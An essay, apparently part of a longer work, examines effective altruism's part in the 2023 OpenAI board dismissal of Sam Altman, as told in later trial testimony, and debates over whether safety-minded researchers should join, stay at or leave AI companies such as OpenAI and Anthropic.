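In November 2023, a year after FTX collapsed, two OpenAI board members with ties to effective altruism voted to dismiss Sam Altman after hearing complaints about him. Altman was a co-founder and the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The effective altruism leaders who heard complaints about Bankman-Fried in 2018 had done little about them. Altman returned within days, and many people blamed effective altruism for the episode. Most of those involved have since testified under oath, because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued the company.

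### The board and its duty

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders didn't want a single for-profit company to control superintelligence, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Four years later they needed far more money than donors would give, so they created a for-profit company under the non-profit and took money from investors. The non-profit's board stayed in charge.

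The directors of an ordinary company have a fiduciary duty, which legally requires them to put its interests before their own. OpenAI went further in its charter, writing that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", a line that lawyers quoted in court, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that the directors of a non-profit must be faithful to its mission and may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing it (Piedmont Exedra). Musk's side paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony is a conventional account of what non-profit boards do.

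Six people sat on the board in November 2023.

| Director | Main position | Role in effective altruism | Voted to dismiss Altman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | None comparable | No vote |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president | None comparable | No vote |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | None comparable | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Co-founder of the website Quora | None comparable | Yes |
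| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | Had worked at Open Philanthropy | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Had been a trustee of Effective Ventures' British charity | Yes |

Toner's tie to effective altruism was also institutional. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's heads, took a seat on OpenAI's board. Toner joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it.

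### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive (Hayden Field, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, 2026). When they told Altman, he warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos. He testified that he called it "a terrible way to execute it" and they said it was too late to stop (Lopatto, 2026). Brockman learned in an eight-minute call that he had lost his board seat. He says nobody gave him a reason, and he resigned soon afterwards (Lopatto, 2026).

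The blog post said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. On Saturday OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the cause was a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with finances or safety practices. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, who also denied that the board had dismissed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety".

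Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. By Monday afternoon more than 95% of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman came back. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he did so because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed. Altman was back within days. Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed on it.

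### The case for an effective altruist coup

On the day of the dismissal, the journalist Kara Swisher heard that supporters of OpenAI's for-profit company had fallen out with supporters of its non-profit (Fortune, 2023). A more pointed explanation soon became common, which was that effective altruists had removed Altman because they feared AI.

Much evidence supported the view that the board dismissed Altman over AI safety. Two of the three outside directors came from effective altruism, a movement that had warned about AI for years, and the charter gave the board the power to halt work on AGI. Under Altman, OpenAI had that month released customisable chatbots, a step towards AI agents, and the release reportedly infuriated Sutskever. Altman was also trying to raise billions for a chip company that might speed up AI everywhere. Sutskever suggested to staff that the board had needed to remove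 Altman so that OpenAI's AGI would be good for everyone. In October Toner had published a paper that praised Anthropic, a rival with roots in effective altruism, and during the crisis the board discussed a merger between the two companies. Shear, whom the board chose to run OpenAI, had publicly argued for slowing AI down.

When the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner answered that it would be consistent. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone could well accept the collapse of one company to reduce that risk.

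Toner's remark is also a fairly literal reading of the charter, since a board whose first duty is to humanity can't assume that the company must survive. But it was a disastrous thing to say to people whose jobs depended on the company. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought she was "definitely" wrong that weekend.

### Sutskever's memo and Murati's complaints

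In October 2025 Musk's and OpenAI's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but this wasn't feasible while most directors were friendly with Altman. Several of those directors left in quick succession. At the request of the outside directors, probably D'Angelo, Sutskever then collected his evidence in a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever thought the right response was to dismiss Altman.

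The parts of the memo that the lawyers discussed are mostly about management. In one, Sutskever wrote that Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. In another, he wrote that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected Dario Amodei's demand to take charge of all research. Amodei later left to found Anthropic. Sutskever wrote the memo for three readers, two of whom had worked in effective altruism, so he would have had little reason to hide a fear of AI from them if that had been his real motive.

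Sutskever also didn't behave like a member of Toner's faction. He hadn't dealt with her or McCauley often in 2023. He thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish a paper like hers, and at one point he told Altman he supported asking her to leave the board.

Many of his screenshots came from Murati, who had already written a list of her complaints in September 2022, apparently for Altman himself. It described constant panic, shifting priorities and pressure to reach $100 million in revenue by whatever means. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related", and said Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). But she had wanted him to stay, and had pressed the board for a fuller explanation.

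### The directors' reasons

Toner testified that the dismissal followed a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). One example she gave was that the board had treated Altman as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI, then learned that he owned a venture fund linked to the company. Altman said he didn't benefit from the fund, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Toner also described Altman's proposal to give several hundred thousand dollars to a political campaign by Will Hurd, whom Altman expected to rejoin the board. Altman dropped the idea after Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

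*‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes McCauley's deposition in Musk's lawsuit, in which she agreed that six matters had contributed to the decision to dismiss Altman.

| What McCauley said Altman did | Did it concern his honesty or openness? | Did it concern safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board | No | Yes |
| Said that a safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4 (Toner later learned it had approved one) | Yes | Yes |
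| Didn't disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that had skipped a safety review | Yes | Yes |
| Didn't tell the board before releasing ChatGPT | Yes | Not mainly |
| Falsely claimed that McCauley wanted Toner off the board | Yes | No |
| Falsely claimed that lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review | Yes | Yes |

Altman disputes this account. He told the court that he hadn't tried to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings". He described what happened as a breakdown of trust and a big difference of opinion.

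Five of the six matters concern honesty or openness, which fits the board's original statement. But four also concern safety, so Lightcap and Shear overstated how separate the two were. The directors thought they couldn't rely on what Altman told them about safety checks, though they don't seem to have disagreed with him about how dangerous a particular model was. Any board might object to that, but one that expected AI to become dangerous would object more strongly. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit, and just didn't want his "hand on agi".

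The movement's influence was probably strongest here. Belief in extreme stakes can explain why Toner and McCauley thought a lack of candour justified dismissing a very successful chief executive. It explains less about Sutskever, whose worries about AI came from building it. Reuters reported that he told the court Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI.

Every witness had a personal interest in the matter. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, and by 2026 both Sutskever and Murati ran competing AI companies. Sutskever also held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. All four had reason to say that Altman had lied to them rather than that they had panicked about AI. But Murati's list and Sutskever's memo were written before the dismissal, when nobody had to answer charges of fanaticism.

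The votes are also evidence against the idea that effective altruists staged a coup. Toner and McCauley were two of the six directors. If either Sutskever or D'Angelo had sided with Altman and Brockman, the board would have split three to three and Altman would have kept his job.

D'Angelo also had a quarrel with Altman, who had suggested in April 2023 that he leave the board because Quora's chatbot service, Poe, created a conflict of interest. Toner testified that the board had already agreed to judge such conflicts by whether a director was closely involved with a company training its own competing models, and Quora wasn't training any. She suspected that Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had become a more active overseer.

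### Secrecy and haste

Sutskever sent his memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make" the directors' discussions "disappear". Toner conceded in testimony, reported by Field and Lopatto (2026), that the board never asked Altman or Brockman for their side, looked at their personnel files or consulted Microsoft. By contrast, Ben Pace gave Nonlinear's founders three hours to respond, even though he had no power over the organisation.

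Belief in extreme stakes might explain the lack of proper procedure, though Sutskever, the most secretive of the four, had no role in the movement. The directors also had a more immediate reason for secrecy. By their account, Altman had already tried to remove D'Angelo and had misquoted McCauley in a way that could have helped to remove Toner. If he had learned of their plans, he might have changed the board's membership before it could vote.

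That justifies keeping the plan from Altman but doesn't justify failing to check the evidence. The memo named several people the directors could have questioned discreetly, and Sutskever knew of no attempt to do so. He hadn't approached them either. He had relied on Murati for the claim about GPT-4 Turbo, and he admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone through a safety review. Murati later supported part of that claim under oath, answering "no" when asked whether Altman had told her the truth about the lawyers' advice (Futurism's *Under Oath*).

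Asked why the process had been rushed, Sutskever said that the directors were inexperienced "in board matters". One of them, Toner, was 31. This was the simplest explanation anyone gave, and it did not involve ideology. The movement may still have contributed indirectly, because it tended to give intelligent people who shared its goals jobs for which they had little training.

### Misjudging the staff

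None of the four seems to have expected the staff to revolt. Even Sutskever, who saw them every day, told the lawyers that he hadn't expected employees "to feel strongly either way". So the insularity of Toner and McCauley, who didn't work at OpenAI and didn't always attend board meetings in person, doesn't seem enough to explain the mistake.

The directors probably underestimated, among other things, how much money mattered to employees. While Microsoft was considering hiring everyone, Lightcap estimated that buying out employees' shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's. The lower figure averages more than $30 million per employee, though senior people held much more than junior ones. The outside directors had no shares, and Sutskever testified that he wasn't worried about losing his. Directors who care mainly about a mission may underestimate how much a payout matters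 to everyone else, and effective altruists, many of whom give away part of their income, may be especially prone to this.

The board had also relied on Murati to explain the decision to employees. Toner called her "remarkably passive" and complained that she was waiting to see which way the wind would blow without realising "that she was the wind". Murati, however, testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). More openness might have helped with both problems. Employees who were told only that Altman hadn't been candid couldn't tell whether he had lied about a safety test or failed to mention something minor.

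Effective altruists at OpenAI evidently didn't act as a bloc. More than 95% of employees signed the letter, so most of the company's safety researchers must have signed too, unless they were a tiny minority of the staff. Some may have signed because their colleagues were watching.

### The talks with Anthropic

Within two days of the dismissal, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. The Information noted that this could have made Dario Amodei the head of both companies. Sutskever remembered a call on which Dario and Daniela Amodei were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the proposal was abandoned almost immediately. He testified that he was "very unhappy" about the proposed merger but that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. He didn't know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached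 her.

When the transcript came out, Toner objected publicly. In a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, she wrote that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen" and disputed his recollection that the other directors had supported a merger. At the trial she called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Her statements are consistent, since a director can consider an option without favouring it, but her memory of the brief discussion two years earlier still differs from his.

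OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky had run, and that Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. Ties like these could make one rival seem more trustworthy than the others. But Sutskever had worked with both Amodeis at OpenAI for years, and anyone looking for people who could run a leading AI company at a weekend's notice would have thought of them. OpenAI had even promised in its charter to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, although Anthropic hadn't clearly done so. The tie would have been a good reason for Toner to declare an interest before the discussion, but it isn't evidence that she helped dismiss Altman to bring about the merger.

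Helen Toner's paper, written with two colleagues at Georgetown, contrasted Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. Altman could reasonably have complained about a director publicly comparing her company unfavourably with a competitor. But the claim that he then misreported McCauley's opinion to Sutskever damaged his standing with the board. The paper appeared about a year after Murati wrote her list, and by then Sutskever had already begun to consider removing Altman.

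The attempt to add safety experts to the board is better evidence that it recruited from a narrow circle. The candidates included Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. All were qualified, but a board that already had two directors from the movement could have looked more widely outside it. Altman generally proposed people with start-up experience. Toner testified that Altman was partly responsible for the resulting deadlock, which left the board with six members.

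### The WilmerHale review and the verdict

After Altman returned, OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the board had acted hastily, without making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and hadn't expected to destabilise the company.

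Later testimony largely agrees with this, though the summary understates how often the directors' doubts about Altman's candour involved safety checks. Toner hasn't changed her mind. In December 2023 she said the aim had been to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission" (Fortune, 2023). In May 2024, after the review, she said all four directors had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024).

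OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the evidence. Shivon Zilis, a former director, complained at the trial that the firm hadn't told the public what really happened. She works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she isn't a neutral critic. McCauley had doubted whether Bret Taylor, one of the two new directors who oversaw the review, could be impartial about Altman, but Sutskever knew of no reason to question Taylor's independence.

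The trial ended without a ruling on whether Altman had misled the board or whether the directors had been right to dismiss him. On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal.

### Effective altruism's standing afterwards

The dismissal damaged the movement's reputation again when it had barely begun to recover from FTX. Platformer wrote that the board had made AI safety advocates look like "laughingstocks", but argued that the board had been right to worry about how companies build AI. Employees had a more personal grievance, since two directors with ties to effective altruism had helped put their jobs and shares at risk. Two years later, OpenAI's lawyer was still asking witnesses about Toner's links to Open Philanthropy.

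The movement also lost its direct influence over the company. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. OpenAI disbanded two of its safety teams in 2024, and Campbell and several other safety staff left. It is unclear how much of this was a reaction to the dismissal. Campbell had already seen the company shift its focus from research towards products, and Microsoft's investment would have pushed it that way under any board.

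Safety work continued at OpenAI without the directors from effective altruism. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies AI safety, joined the board in August 2024. He told the court that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety and that he hadn't seen the company put profit first. In February 2026, OpenAI hired a new head of preparedness, the team that assesses severe risks, from Anthropic (TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*). Evidently, OpenAI distrusted effective altruists as directors but still wanted to employ people who had worked with them.

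## Joining, leaving and speaking out at AI companies

Effective altruists and rationalists have argued for years about whether people who fear AI should work for the companies that build it, and neither movement has agreed on an answer. An employee can do safety research on the newest models and may influence how the company behaves, but may also help it build something dangerous sooner. Many newcomers get their answer from the careers service 80,000 Hours, whose advice on the question has become more cautious.

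### The advice from 80,000 Hours

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours published a review of jobs at leading AI companies. It said that many roles had a high potential to reduce the risks from AI, and listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance as a further advantage. 80000_Hours and Koehler (2024) explained on the movement's forum that events over the following year had made them more concerned. The revised review, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), gives "it's complicated" as its overall recommendation. It changes "many roles" to "some roles" and no longer lists influence over the company as an advantage, saying that such influence probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job.

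Most of the events that worried the reviewers happened at OpenAI. After the board dismissed Altman, he returned and the board was replaced. In spring 2024, several senior safety researchers resigned, reportedly because OpenAI hadn't given their team the 20% of its computing power it had publicly promised.

The revised advice depends on what a job mainly involves. 80,000 Hours often recommends safety research and some policy work. It also often recommends information security, because a stolen model is dangerous whoever built it. It advises readers to avoid jobs that make models more powerful or help the company sell them, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to want it to succeed. The reviewers disagree with applicants who sometimes argue that taking a harmful job does no extra harm if someone else would have taken it. They say a company usually offers a job to the person it expects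 to do it best, so the runner-up would probably have done the harmful work less well.

In July 2024, Raemon (2024) called OpenAI manipulative and reckless in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* and wanted the movement to stop advertising its vacancies. 80,000 Hours kept listing jobs in security and direct safety work but dropped those with a looser connection to safety. Critics replied that a listing looks like an endorsement even with a disclaimer, and that OpenAI could call almost any job "alignment". One critic doubted that anyone who needed a job board to tell them about OpenAI would do much good there. That seems right for alignment researchers, but it is less convincing for an experienced security engineer at a bank, who may never have thought of applying to an AI company.

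80,000 Hours also has a conflict of interest, which it discloses in a footnote. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, and she owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone deciding whether to join Anthropic should probably also ask a person with no such ties, though the conflict doesn't make the advice wrong, and the revision was harsher on OpenAI than the original.

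Some members of these movements oppose working at any leading AI company. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that none of these companies has a workable plan for aligning AI that is smarter than people. It adds that one more researcher is unlikely to change that, and that a contract may stop the researcher from taking any useful discovery elsewhere.

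### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead a team studying how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. At the end of October 2025 he left to help Anthropic write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) defends the move, though he gives AI at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that. He also writes that a wiser world would not allow any company to build superintelligence with what people know today.

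Carlsmith's case for joining is that a leading AI company, unlike outsiders, can test safety methods on the newest models, set standards that competitors copy and warn the public with a developer's authority. He expects Anthropic to do more of this than its rivals, and thinks the benefit outweighs the harm it does by speeding up the race. He thinks today's industry would be worse without Anthropic, but adds in a footnote that one must also consider what its staff would be doing instead. This is a large qualification, because if Anthropic's safety researchers were all working for governments, universities and non-profits, the industry without it might be better than he supposes.

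Carlsmith would consider joining Anthropic even if it did more harm than good. Someone who joins a harmful organisation will normally add to the harm, because most of the work there contributes to it, but a safety researcher's own work may reduce it. Carlsmith says this is true of people he knows at institutions he trusts less than Anthropic. He may be right, but almost any safety-minded employee could say the same of their own work, and they all have a financial reason to believe it.

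He admits several ways in which the job could affect his judgement or other people's.

| Risk | What Carlsmith planned to do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| He absorbs his colleagues' views | Keep talking to people who see AI differently | He can't tell in advance whether a change of mind will come from good arguments |
| Money makes it hard to criticise or leave | Live so that he could afford to resign and to see his shares fall | He would still gain if the company did well |
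| He censors himself | Get approval only for writing about his work at Anthropic, and tell its press staff informally about other pieces on AI | Informal pressure, confidential information and lack of time |
| People take his move as an endorsement | Publish his disagreements with the company | Most people will see only where he works |
| Too many safety researchers end up in one company | Nothing; he accepts this cost | Shared mistakes, and fewer people willing to criticise Anthropic |

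One reader asked why Carlsmith would accept shares at all, since someone who helps judge a model shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by finding it unsafe. This is a good objection, because modest spending makes it easier to resign but doesn't remove the financial reason to hope the company is right. Carlsmith points out that he already owned shares in other AI-related companies, so he had some of this bias before. But he had much less power then to affect their value.

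Another reader thought the post made a complete argument against working at Anthropic but drew the wrong conclusion, and accused Carlsmith of talking himself into it. When the forum votes were last noted, 16 people disagreed with this comment and three agreed, while six disagreed with Carlsmith's post and three agreed. At least some readers apparently thought he was sincere but wrong.

### Bengio's call to leave

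Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, took the opposite position in an open letter published by Transformer in October 2026. He asked employees who put safety first to leave the leading companies (Bengio, 2026). He wrote as a scientist rather than as an effective altruist. He had spent years playing down his colleagues' warnings because he loved the work, and he suspected that his readers were making the same mistake.

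Bengio grants that employees have real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes suffers because their main aim is to get the next model out. He also rejects the argument that America must reach self-improving AI before China, or one company before another, because he thinks none of them is ready to build it safely.

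Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded that is trying to build AI that won't deceive people. He tells readers that it lacks "time, and people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to the work. He therefore has an interest in the answer, though he can also offer some of his readers another job.

Carlsmith and Bengio agree that the danger is serious, that no company has an adequate plan and that the world should slow down. They disagree mainly about whether people inside can change what a company does. Some evidence suggests they can. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on safeguards for more capable models, seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did badly in the company's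 own alignment tests, which people had to design and run. Bengio's best evidence is that all the companies are still moving fast, despite years of employing people who worry about the danger.

The number of people who leave together also matters. A company can replace one alignment researcher who resigns, and the replacement may be less worried about safety, but if a hundred resign in the same week, it may have to negotiate. OpenAI's staff showed this in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave and got Altman reinstated within days. Nobody has organised anything similar on behalf of safety, and Bengio's letter leaves the decision to each reader individually.

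### Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit terms

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI also had a financial reason to keep quiet. The company asked them to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise itself. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI since 2022, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. The following month the journalist Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's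 vested shares and wouldn't do so. It released former employees from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

In June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

Kokotajlo had worked for AI Impacts and the Center on Long-Term Risk, two research groups with roots in effective altruism and rationalism, and had posted on LessWrong for years. Piper had also been active in effective altruism since university. After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, and Scott Alexander helped to write its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*. His friends in the movements gave him colleagues and an audience for his next job. But when he refused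 to sign, he did not know that any of this would happen or that he would keep his money.

Anthropic also had secret non-disparagement agreements, so OpenAI's terms can't be blamed on hostility to the safety movement. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic's use of them was bad, and says its co-founder Sam McCandlish described them misleadingly at first and later clarified his account. Anthropic has since stopped using such agreements and no longer enforces the old ones.

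### The resignations of 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, rather than on safety. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his announcement reached 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's, who had led safety work at OpenAI until 2024.

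According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety research was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he didn't claim it was fake. He believed his colleagues could see the danger but carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

Headlines correctly said that Coxon had given up his shares, but he didn't own them yet, because he had been at Anthropic for four months and employees had to stay for six. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still had shares in OpenAI, so he was also criticising a company whose success would make him richer.

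Anthropic's responses were surprisingly friendly. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, publicly agreed that AI might kill everyone and put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%. According to paddo, Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", then published a plan to keep building AI. The reaction outside the company was rougher, with Elon Musk calling the affair a psychological operation.

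Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he describes colleagues who were terrified of what they were building but felt trapped. They thought that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, and that they might take part in an enormous harm if they continued. Benton was joining METR, which tests AI models, and hoped to show that outsiders can check AI companies.

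By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He called the company's culture "broken", according to an October 2026 article by Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

| Person | Company | Work there | Documented tie to either movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Governance and forecasting | Yes, through earlier jobs and years of posts on LessWrong |
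| Benton | Anthropic | Safety research | A professional one, through the move to METR |
| Coxon | Anthropic, earlier OpenAI | Pretraining | None known |
| Robinson | OpenAI | Safety reports | None known |

Commentators can easily assume that Coxon is a rationalist. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) uses his resignation to introduce a long history of the rationalists, on the grounds that the loudest warnings about AI come from their subculture. This isn't evidence that Coxon is a rationalist, though it may be a reason to study the subculture. If he isn't one, his resignation is some evidence against the idea that people fear AI only because their friends do.

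### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch AI in April 2025 because they wanted to move faster, unlike the researchers in the cases above, who thought their employers were moving too fast. Epoch AI tracks trends such as the growth in computing power used to train models, and had received much of its money from Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work. Their new company, Mechanize, set out to automate all work, starting with simulated offices in which AI systems could practise ordinary jobs.

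Many people in the movements felt betrayed. They said donors had paid for Epoch's research to help the world prepare for dangerous AI, and that the three were now using the knowledge and reputation they had gained there to speed up its arrival. In response, the forum user casebash called for more careful hiring.

In their defence, the founders had argued openly for some time that the risks were smaller, and the benefits of automation larger, than most safety researchers thought. Epoch had also done the research its donors paid for and published most of it for anyone to use. It's hard to see what promise the three had broken, just as a malaria research charity wouldn't normally expect its statisticians to stay out of the drug industry for life.

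A better complaint is that people may have trusted Epoch's staff with unpublished ideas because they thought the staff were allies. Epoch had already damaged such trust over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch didn't say so publicly until December 2024, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have been more open. Clear rules about funding and confidential information would deal with this problem directly, whereas hiring only people who fear AI would leave it unsolved and make Epoch's forecasts less believable to everyone else.

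### How many leave

A few famous resignations are weak evidence of how often people leave or why. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were also eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way round.

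The figures are consistent with safety-minded staff preferring Anthropic, but also with the simpler explanation that people stay at a company whose shares are rising quickly. They cover all kinds of employees, don't include anyone's reasons, and predate the events of 2026.

The only figure for safety staff alone is a rough estimate. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left after a series of departures that year. The group shrank by nearly half in months, whereas OpenAI as a whole lost about a third of its recruits over two years. One former employee's count of a small group can't be precise, and OpenAI had disbanded one of its safety teams in the meantime, but the difference is large enough to suggest that safety researchers were leaving unusually fast.

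### What keeps insiders quiet

Defenders of effective altruism and rationalism can say that the movements make dissent easier, because a researcher who quits can expect sympathy, advice and perhaps a job at a non-profit. Kokotajlo and Benton fit this description. Bengio's offer shows that such help can also come from outside the movements, and Coxon left without any known help from either one. He announced in The Next Web that he was leaving the industry altogether.

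Critics reply that friendship and status keep most insiders quiet. 80,000 Hours likewise warns that staff may adopt their colleagues' views for social reasons and that high pay makes some people stay longer than they think they should. It mainly recommends keeping friends outside the company, particularly in the broader safety community. This advice suits someone who moves to a company from a university far away. It works less well in Berkeley, where a researcher's friends outside Anthropic may have partners, former colleagues or housemates inside it. Those friends may be reluctant to say that the job is a mistake.

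Insiders have spoken publicly about the danger itself. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later took steps to pause training, partly in response to such concerns, though both were reportedly also working on more powerful models. The signatories were a minority. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, about four times the number who signed.

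Employees can also say that AI is dangerous much more easily when their chief executive says so too. Criticising their own employer is harder, and most of the people who have done so by name had already left. In November 2026, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke at a protest against self-improving AI outside the company's headquarters. His former colleagues would have found it awkward to join him, whatever their views, and some stood to become very rich from the listing.

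Friendship may not be what holds these colleagues back. Coxon and Benton, who knew them, mostly describe people who think the race will go on without them and that they can do the most good by staying. In a TIME interview that Bengio quotes, Coxon called the mood one of "almost resignation". Money, confidentiality and loyalty would also keep people silent at an oil company or a bank with no ties to effective altruism.

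If friendship matters more than job, pay or fears about AI, employees with many effective altruist or rationalist friends should criticise their company less than colleagues who are similar in those three respects. Nobody has made that comparison. Former OpenAI employees would be a good group to study first, because the company released them from their promises not to criticise it in 2024, so they all became free to speak at about the same time.

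## Anthropic and the movement it came from

Anthropic has closer ties to effective altruism than any other leading AI company. If the movement has changed how any large business behaves, the change should be easiest to find at Anthropic. But Anthropic competes with OpenAI and Google for customers, and it went public in November 2026, so it could have ordinary commercial reasons for much of what it does.

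### The ties and the public distance

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the seven left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had clashed personally. Most of Anthropic's first employees came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists.

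Some of the ties are older than the company. Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Amanda Askell, an early employee, was the 67th. Amodei also wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog, and he shared a house with Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano while he and Christiano were advising Open Philanthropy. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, published a blog post in 2019 called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist", as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports.

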